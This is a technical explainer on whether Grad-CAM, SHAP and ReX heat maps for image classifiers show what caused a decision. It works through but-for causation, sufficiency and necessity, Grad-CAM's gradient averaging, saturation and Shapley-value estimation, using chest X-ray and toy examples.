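# Grad-CAM, SHAP and ReX: do explanations of image classifiers show what caused the decision?

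## What would count as a causal explanation of a classifier's decision?

Grad-CAM, SHAP and ReX are methods for explaining why an image classifier gave a particular picture its label. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel and computes a score for every class it can assign, such as "bus", "ladybug" or "pneumonia". It then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a class is the classifier's confidence in that class, and the class with the highest confidence is its decision.

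An image classifier gives no reasons for its output, and inspecting the program does not reveal them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a chest X-ray network with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, and nobody can find the grounds for a diagnosis by reading them. One way around this problem is to compute a post-hoc explanation, which is further information about one decision of a trained model that was not designed to explain itself.

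The three methods compute different things. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients, or rates of change, inside the network to mark the regions of an image that raise the score of a class. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) divides the output score among the inputs by a rule from game theory. ReX, described in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to get the same label. Two older methods are often used for comparison. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) fits a simple model, usually linear, to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. RISE (Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018) covers random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the classifier's average confidence when that pixel is visible.

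Most of these methods produce an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each input feature mattered to one output. A heat map, also called a saliency map, shows these scores as colours over the picture. ReX also computes such a map, but only as a step towards finding its set of pixels.

SHAP, LIME, RISE and ReX all compute their scores using some form of masking, which means replacing chosen pixels with something else and running the classifier again. The replacement, called the baseline value, may be black, a blur, or a piece of another image. The choice matters because a pixel makes a difference only relative to what replaces it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tell users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they chose an all-black image, since the background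 is black. In a photograph taken at night, black could be part of the scene.

Even a small 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, far too many to try every combination. Methods therefore often mask or show pixels in groups, called superpixels. LIME takes its groups from a separate program that clusters pixels of similar colour or texture, while ReX starts with a few random rectangles and divides the promising ones into smaller pieces.

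### The cause of the label and the cause of the disease

The question "Why is this X-ray labelled pneumonia?" can be about the program or about the patient, and the answers can differ completely. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Technicians at both sites put a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and the tokens often differ between sites. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 86% of the time.

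A network trained on the pooled images reached 93% on new images from the same two hospitals, but 82% on images from Indiana. To find out why, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that only the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals changed. With equal rates, the network scored 74% on the same two hospitals and 73% on Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 90% and 64%. The network had probably picked up signs of the hospital. A second network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each, and its heat maps highlighted the metal token. The pneumonia network could have used the token too, though this is not direct proof that it did. If it did, the token would be a cause of the network's label, even though it does not cause pneumonia.

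Grad-CAM, SHAP and ReX address only the question about the program. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formalizes the distinction by separating the true features of the object from the numbers given to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can change the numbers and leave the true features alone. Any resulting change in the output is an effect of the inputs on the program, and the experiment makes no claim about anything outside the computer. In the world, causation may even run the other way. Pneumonia causes the pale area on the X-ray, while in the program the pale area causes the label.

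People do confuse what causes a model's prediction with what causes the outcome in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales figure in the model raises the predicted drownings, but banning ice cream would not prevent any. They prove that the two kinds of cause coincide under certain conditions, including that the data leave out no relevant variable, that the model has learned the probabilities exactly, and that no input is an effect of the outcome. A model that predicts disease from X-rays fails the last condition, because the disease affects how the X-ray looks.

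Intervening on an input means setting it to a chosen value and watching the output, rather than looking at cases where it happens to have that value. Janzing and colleagues give an example of a program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs always agree, and each value occurs half the time. Seeing that the second input is 1 is therefore enough to predict an output of 1 with certainty. But if we set the second input to 1 and let the first vary as it usually does, the output is still 1 only half the time, because the second input has no effect on it.

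Interventions are easy to make on images. As Chockler and colleagues point out, covering some pixels does not alter the others, whereas changing one thing in a body or an economy changes other things too. Anyone who can run the classifier can run nearly any experiment on it, but it is harder to decide which experiment would show why the classifier made its decision.

### A decision that no single patch explains

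The natural candidate is the but-for test, which courts use to decide who caused an injury. An act is a cause if the injury would not have happened without it. For an image classifier, the test means masking one part of the image at a time and checking whether the label changes.

The but-for test is known to fail when either of two events would have been enough to produce the outcome. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so according to the test neither caused the fire, which is absurd. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same case and finds that only the lightning and the match together are a but-for cause.

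A classifier can behave this way. Suppose an image has three patches, A, B and C, and a classifier labels it "bus" if A is visible, or if B and C are both visible. Let 1 stand for "bus" and 0 for any other label.

| Visible patches | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C (the original image) | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 0 |
| C only | 0 |
| none | 0 |

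Masking one patch at a time never changes the label. Without A, patches B and C still give "bus", and without either B or C, patch A still does. The one-at-a-time test therefore finds no cause, even though the label depends only on these three patches and disappears when all three are masked.

This problem arises with real images. Chockler and colleagues ran ReX on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus". The front tyre was also enough, together with a small rectangle of the rear one. The X-rays may be a more serious case. In a sample of 100 NIH images, Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the metal token would probably have left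 the hospital just as recognisable, and someone who tried only that would have ruled out a fault the network may well have had.

### Four things "this pixel mattered" can mean

Saying that a pixel matters to a decision can mean that a small change to the pixel changes the score. A gradient measures this but, like the but-for test, it can miss a cause when another is sufficient. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs and then levels off. When both inputs are fully on, switching either one to zero changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that a model ignores a feature everywhere, that it ignores the feature near one input, and that it has zero slope at that input. Each claim implies the next, but the reverse does not hold. A zero gradient at one image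 is therefore the weakest evidence of the three that a pixel is irrelevant. For example, patch B makes no difference in the original image but determines the decision when A is masked and C is not.

It can also mean that the pixel is responsible for a share of the score. Masking all three patches lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a total of 1 must be divided among A, B and C. This requires a rule for how much to assign to B, which contributes nothing without C. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the different combinations of features it might join, so each share summarizes many experiments rather than the result of any single one.

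The other two meanings are about sets of pixels. In one, a pixel belongs to a sufficient set, which means the label stays the same when only the pixels in that set are shown and the rest are masked. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. The example has two minimal sufficient sets, A by itself and B with C. In the other meaning, a pixel belongs to a necessary set, which means the label changes when only the pixels in that set are masked. The smallest necessary sets in the example are A with B, and A with C. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines both kinds of set for images.

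Causal sufficiency and causal necessity do not imply each other. In logic, "x is sufficient for y" and "y is necessary for x" are the same statement, but *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) warns that this equivalence does not carry over to causes. In the example, A is sufficient for "bus" but not necessary for it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) explains that, in general, a set can preserve the output while important features remain outside it. That paper also sets a stricter condition for a necessary set than Kelly and Chockler do. Masking the set must bring the output close to the model's average output when it has no information about the image, whereas Kelly and Chockler require only that the label change.

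Testing features one at a time runs into the same difficulty. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature is by changing it alone, and how sufficient it is by fixing it and letting everything else vary. The necessity measure is zero for all three patches. The sufficiency measure identifies only A as keeping the label the same however the other patches vary. Neither measure shows that B and C together are also sufficient.

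Patch B therefore matters in the third and fourth senses but not in the first, and no further experiment will show which answer is right, because the questions are different. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not interchange methods or benchmark them against each other unless the methods are known to target the same notion of relevance. This standard is hard to meet when comparing Grad-CAM, SHAP and ReX. One of them may do worse simply because the benchmark tests the notion of relevance that another method targets.

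### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong, whatever question it answers. The usual terms for discussing this come from research on language-processing systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an interpretation faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. A heat map is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it matches what a person expects to matter. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or whether the explanation was faithful.

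Plausibility is easy to check by asking people, but faithfulness is harder because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of the process. For images, the proxies are mostly masking experiments.

A map that highlights the bus is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the classifier decided, because training rewards a classifier for correct labels and not for using the cues a person would use. Chockler and colleagues show a ladybug that a classifier still recognises from less than 1% of the image, though a person would not describe a ladybug by so small a part. An odd-looking explanation is ambiguous for the same reason. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, observe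 that an explanation that makes no sense may point to a problem with the system. It may equally point to a problem with the explanation, and we can't tell which by looking at the map.

An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when it looks plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case. The same mistake is possible with the X-rays. If a network's output varies with the hospital, a heat map centred on the lungs looks right and gives a doctor a reason to trust the network, although the informative map would be the absurd-looking one centred on the metal token.

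## How does Grad-CAM make a heat map from gradients?

The simplest way to make a heat map from gradients is to take the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of pixel values, so that the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but very close to any one image its score changes almost like a weighted sum. If $I_0$ is the image, $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $I$ is another image very near $I_0$, then

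$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $w$ holds one derivative for each pixel in each colour channel. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs and keep each pixel's largest derivative across red, green and blue. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot, up or down.

Maps of this kind are detailed but noisy, and they can fail to tell classes apart. Selvaraju and colleagues applied guided backpropagation, a sharpened version of the pixel gradient, to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" looks nearly the same as the map for "boxer". Such similar maps do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

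### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer of the network. It is based on a method that needs no gradients, and both were designed for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer passes many small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while those in late layers may respond to wheels or heads.

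In some networks, the last feature maps already contain a heat map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that add up each final feature map over all its positions and then take a weighted sum of the totals. (Averaging instead of adding changes only the scale.) If $A_p^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that map for class $c$, the score is

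$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\sum_p A_p^k\Big) = \sum_p M_p^c, \qquad M_p^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_p^k$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so $M_p^c$ is exactly the amount that position $p$ adds to the score. The grid of these amounts is the class activation map, or CAM.

Few networks of the time had this structure, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of three well-known classifiers, add the averaging step, and retrain the altered networks on 1.3 million images. In most cases, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. The resulting maps also describe the altered networks rather than the originals.

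### Grad-CAM step by step

To make the same kind of map without changing the network, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the trained weight $w_k^c$ with an average gradient, which can be computed for any convolutional network.

The user picks a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Running the network on the image gives the layer's feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ and the raw class score $y^c$, before the network converts scores into probabilities. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues also preferred raw scores when they generated pictures typical of a class.

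A backward pass then gives the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each map, which leaves one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}$$

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero. This last operation has the name ReLU:

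$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Finally, it enlarges the grid $L^c$ to the size of the image and draws it in colour.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the picture, and because the maps locate objects less well when negative values are included. These reasons are good for locating a cat but weaker for explaining the "cat" score, since evidence against "cat" also helped to determine it. The researchers also offer a second version that reverses the sign of the gradient to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

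The heat map is coarse because the last feature maps are small. In VGG, an older classifier that many of these studies use, they measure 14 by 14. A 224 by 224 image therefore gets only 196 scores, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth edges in a typical Grad-CAM picture come from enlarging this grid to the size of the image. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that heat maps made from them distinguish classes less well.

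Multiplying the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map gives finer detail. For "tiger cat", the combined picture highlights the stripes. But the guided backpropagation map, which supplies this detail, looks much the same for every class, so the picture is weak evidence that the stripes, rather than something else in that region, raised the score for "tiger cat".

### What the averaging loses

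Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so it treats the map's pattern as having the same effect on the score wherever it appears. Suppose a network has one feature map with four cells, and the pattern appears at the top left, where it raises the score, and at the bottom right, where it lowers it.

| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Feature map × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
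| Top left | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The average gradient is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM highlights both corners equally. But if the score is a weighted sum of the four cells, setting the bottom right corner to zero would raise it from 2 to 3. If the two corners had gradients of 1 and −1 instead, the weight would be zero and the whole map blank, even though both corners affect the score.

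Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds over the feature maps:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, this gives 3 and −1, so only the top left corner remains highlighted after the negative values are removed.

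Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks that end in a single fully connected layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the cells. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of its weights, so the products in HiResCAM are the terms that the network adds up to get the score. The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as the standard VGG.

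Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging gradients if the network averages its last feature maps before one final layer, because every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient. In such a network, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heat maps at the last convolutional layer. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all have this structure, so for many popular classifiers, averaging the gradients loses information only if the user picks an earlier layer or changes the end of the network.

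To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to use versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. They report that Grad-CAM's maps always lay some distance from the locations the network used, while HiResCAM's distance was zero. The zero follows from the proof, so it is not an independent test. Their survey is more informative. They showed 42 online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had made which. For most of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less faithful map usually looked more plausible. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map bigger 14% of the time.

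The error can also make a good network look faulty. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network reported lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM picture might have rejected the network for a fault it did not have.

### Heat in a part of the image that cannot matter

A stricter test is to build a network in which part of the image cannot affect the output, so any heat there must be wrong. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did this in theory and in practice in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. For the theory, they used an untrained network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer, and disconnected the lower half of the image from the output. They proved that with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image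 is not black, including in the disconnected half.

Researchers trained a version of VGG with the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps permanently cut off. This hid the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. The network still classified 66.5% of images correctly among 1,000 classes, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. The researchers also made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip.

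Each heat map's score was the square root of the sum of its squared values in the hidden strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A map that correctly ignored the strip would score 0. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set of pictures and 21.6% on the other. A map spread evenly over the image would score 49%, so Grad-CAM did respond to where the network gets its information, but it still highlighted a region that had no influence. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight for the whole image. If a filter for dogs' heads gets a high weight because of the visible dog, the same weight also highlights the head of the hidden dog.

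HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets but had the opposite error, leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank when only 24% was hidden. Each cell of a late feature map draws on a patch of the image much larger than the square it covers in the heat map, so pixels below the cut-off point still influenced the cells above it. HiResCAM's map was therefore wrong for about 80 rows of pixels, even though it was right for the cells. Grad-CAM enlarges its map in the same way, so even a perfect score for every cell would not show exactly which pixels mattered.

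### When the gradient is zero

Gradients have another problem, saturation, which cell-by-cell multiplication does not solve. A score saturates when it has levelled off, so that small changes to the input no longer move it. The three-patch bus classifier, which needs either A or both B and C, behaves this way. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ run from 0, for a masked patch, to 1, for a fully visible one, and let the score be

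$$s = 1 - (1-a)(1-bc)$$

This matches the original classifier whenever each patch is either masked or fully visible. The derivatives of the score are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = 1 - bc, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = (1-a)\,c, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial c} = (1-a)\,b$$

In the original image, all three patches are visible and every derivative is zero, so the plain gradient map is blank. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ were cells of a feature map, the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps would also be blank, because averaging zeros or multiplying by zero gives zero.

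*Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from blood images, argues that Grad-CAM is vulnerable to saturation because it evaluates gradients at a single point. How much this matters depends on the network. In ResNet, the score is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, so the gradient with respect to those maps is the same at every point and the score can't level off as they change. Saturation can occur only in earlier layers, and Grad-CAM's gradient doesn't pass through those when the user chooses the last feature maps. In a network with several fully connected layers, saturation can also occur after the last feature maps, where it does affect Grad-CAM's gradient.

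One remedy is to collect gradients along the way from a baseline to the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call their method integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients met on the way. For a model with output $F$, the share of input $i$ is

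$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the three-patch classifier with an all-zero baseline, the straight line consists of the points $(t,t,t)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The shares are

$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 (1-t^2)\,dt = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_b = \mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,t\,dt = \frac{1}{6}$$

All three patches now get some credit, and A gets the most. The shares add up to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the shares always add up to this difference, and call the property completeness. These shares are also the patches' Shapley values, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from a baseline of 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit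 to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally.

How the total is divided depends on the path, so completeness alone doesn't determine it. If we raise $a$ to 1 first and the other two afterwards, the score reaches 1 before $b$ and $c$ have moved, and A gets all the credit. If we raise $c$, then $b$, then $a$, B gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by arguing that it is the only single path that always gives equal shares to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Their argument is about fairness, and nothing in the network itself gives a reason to prefer one path.

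The result also depends on the baseline. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline any black pixel gets a share of zero, even if the network relies heavily on it being black. Avoiding saturation also doesn't guarantee a map that people find convincing. On the blood images, Kanamugire and Djoumessi found that CAM-type methods consistently highlighted the regions relevant for diagnosis, while fine-grained methods gave less focused maps.

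### Later variants and vision transformers

Many later methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but compute the weights differently. Grad-CAM++, by Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), uses a weighted combination of only the positive gradients, and is meant to work better when a picture contains several objects of the same class. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) concludes that its elaborate formula gives roughly the same weights as averaging the positive gradients. In the four-cell example, that average would raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, and the heat map would still highlight both corners equally. Grad-CAM++ also did worse than Grad-CAM in the hidden-strip test, with scores of nearly 29%.

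Grad-CAM++ can produce sharper maps than Grad-CAM without being more faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++ tightly outlined the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little more. When the network received only the highlighted region, its confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. This test favors larger regions, but the result suggests that the network used more of the hand than Grad-CAM++ highlighted.

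Score-CAM, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), doesn't use gradients. It uses each feature map as a mask on the image, runs the network on the result, and takes the class score as that map's weight. Wang and colleagues developed it because Grad-CAM's weights can be misleading. In one of their examples, they used feature maps as masks and found that the map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the class score less than two maps with lower weights did. But Score-CAM still gives a whole feature map one weight, and it scored between 18% and 20% in the hidden-strip test.

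Researchers are still working on the averaging step. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) replaces the single weight with weights that vary by position, but in one common masking test it improved on Grad-CAM by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Vision transformers pose a more basic difficulty. In a convolutional network, a late cell corresponds roughly to a place in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A mechanism called attention then lets every token take in information from all the others. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on CAM-type methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out that attention relates distant parts of the image, so designers must decide whether an explanation should follow the attention weights, the class token or something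 else.

Many vision transformers predict the label from an extra token, called the class token. In these networks, the patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which examines classifiers of defects in silicon wafers, shows a blank map for a transformer and describes it as expected. It also shows a nearly blank map for a convolutional network, and attributes this to the gradients rather than to a programming error. A blank map may mean only that the method has failed, not that no part of the image mattered.

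### The effect of a very small change

A derivative describes the effect of a small intervention: how fast the score moves when one number changes slightly and everything else in the image stays fixed. Eshghi and colleagues warn that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that gradient methods do not directly measure the causal relationship between image regions and the output. Because the effect of a tiny change is a causal effect, that claim is slightly too strong, but this effect is rarely the one a user has in mind. Someone who wonders whether an X-ray network relies on the metal token wants to know what would happen if the token were removed, not if it were 1% darker.

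The two effects can differ greatly, as the three-patch classifier shows, and the original Grad-CAM experiments suggest that they often do. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the results with their heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked the regions in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The best of the other methods they tried reached 0.220, and they took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. But 0.254 is still a weak correlation, so a Grad-CAM map is a poor guide to what covering a given patch would do.

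Grad-CAM's small changes apply to cells of a feature map inside the network, not to the picture itself. Neighbouring cells draw on many of the same pixels, so there may be no photograph that would change one cell and leave the rest as they were.

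## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the inputs?

SHAP measures how the model's output changes when a feature is missing entirely, rather than changed very slightly. Because this difference depends on which other features are present, SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be added. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the input features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

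The three-patch bus classifier, which needs either A or both B and C, has six orders. Start with every patch masked, reveal the patches one at a time, and credit each rise in the output to the patch just revealed:

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
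| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

SHAP gives patch B a credit of 1/6, whereas the but-for test gave it none. The 1/6 comes entirely from the one order in which B is revealed after C and before A.

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature $i$. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

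$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when we shuffle all the features at random (Martin and Haufe, 2026, *cc-Shapley*). For patch B, only the set {C} produces a gain, and its probability is 1! · 1!/3! = 1/6.

### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

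There are many other ways to divide an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values by naming three properties that the scores should have. They consider explanations that approximate the model by a sum:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is missing. LIME's linear explanations have this form too.

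The first property, local accuracy, requires the sum to equal the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature missing from that input. Consistency applies to pairs of models. If a feature adds at least as much to the second model's output as to the first's, whatever other features are present, its score in the second model must not be lower. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for any fixed way of representing missing features, Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties.

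Local accuracy guarantees that the SHAP values add up to the output for the original image, but not for altered copies of it. For the bus classifier, the values of the visible parts sum to 2/3 when only A is visible and to 1/3 when only B and C are, although the true output is 1 in both cases. The theorem also assumes that we know the output when some features are missing, and most of the later disagreement about SHAP is over what that output should be.

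Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's judgements. In one test, three men earned $5 between them because the best had answered five questions correctly, while the others had answered four and none. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tried. This is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, because it shows how people share credit under a rule they already understand.

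### From three patches to a real image

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every possible set of features. There are 8 sets for three patches and about a million for 20 superpixels. The calculation is infeasible for single pixels, so software estimates the values instead.

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, adapts LIME's method of fitting a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked copies of the image. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, provided that the fit minimizes squared error and has no penalty for complexity:

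$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the fully masked and the fully visible image, which forces the sum to match the model's output on both. The other six versions of the three-patch image each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With 20 superpixels, a copy that shows only one has about 49,000 times the weight of a copy that shows ten, although far fewer copies show only one.

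KernelSHAP runs the classifier on only a sample of the possible copies. Lundberg and Lee found that this gave accurate estimates from fewer runs than sampling separately for each feature. They still used 50,000 samples to explain a handwritten digit pixel by pixel.

Two other estimators reduce computation by using the network's gradients or internal layers. DeepSHAP builds on Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activations for an input with those for a baseline input. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them using the chain rule. The result is approximate because the method treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear when combining the components.

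GradientSHAP computes gradients at random points between the image and baselines drawn from other images, which in effect averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, so taking more samples makes GradientSHAP more stable but does not necessarily bring it closer to the Shapley values.

Superpixels make the calculation feasible, but they change the answer. If B and C form one superpixel, either that superpixel or A is enough for "bus", so each gets 1/2. As separate inputs, B and C got 1/3 in total. If A and B form one superpixel instead, that superpixel gets all the credit and C gets none. The classifier is the same each time, so a SHAP map made from superpixels depends partly on the program that drew their borders.

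### What is the output when a feature is unknown?

A trained classifier can't run on half an image, so something has to replace the unknown features. The value function, $v$, is the rule for replacing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction into scores, describes the choice of $v$ as often the most consequential in the procedure.

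The simplest rule puts a fixed baseline value, such as grey, in place of every missing pixel. Most of the theoretical argument, however, is about two rules that average over many replacements. The marginal value function keeps the known features as they are and draws the others from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features:

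$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ are the known values, and $X_{\bar S}$ are the remaining features. For an image, the marginal rule pastes the visible patches onto many other photographs and averages the classifier's output. The conditional rule averages the output over photographs that already contain exactly those patches. No collection has enough such photographs, so a second model has to fill in the rest of the image realistically.

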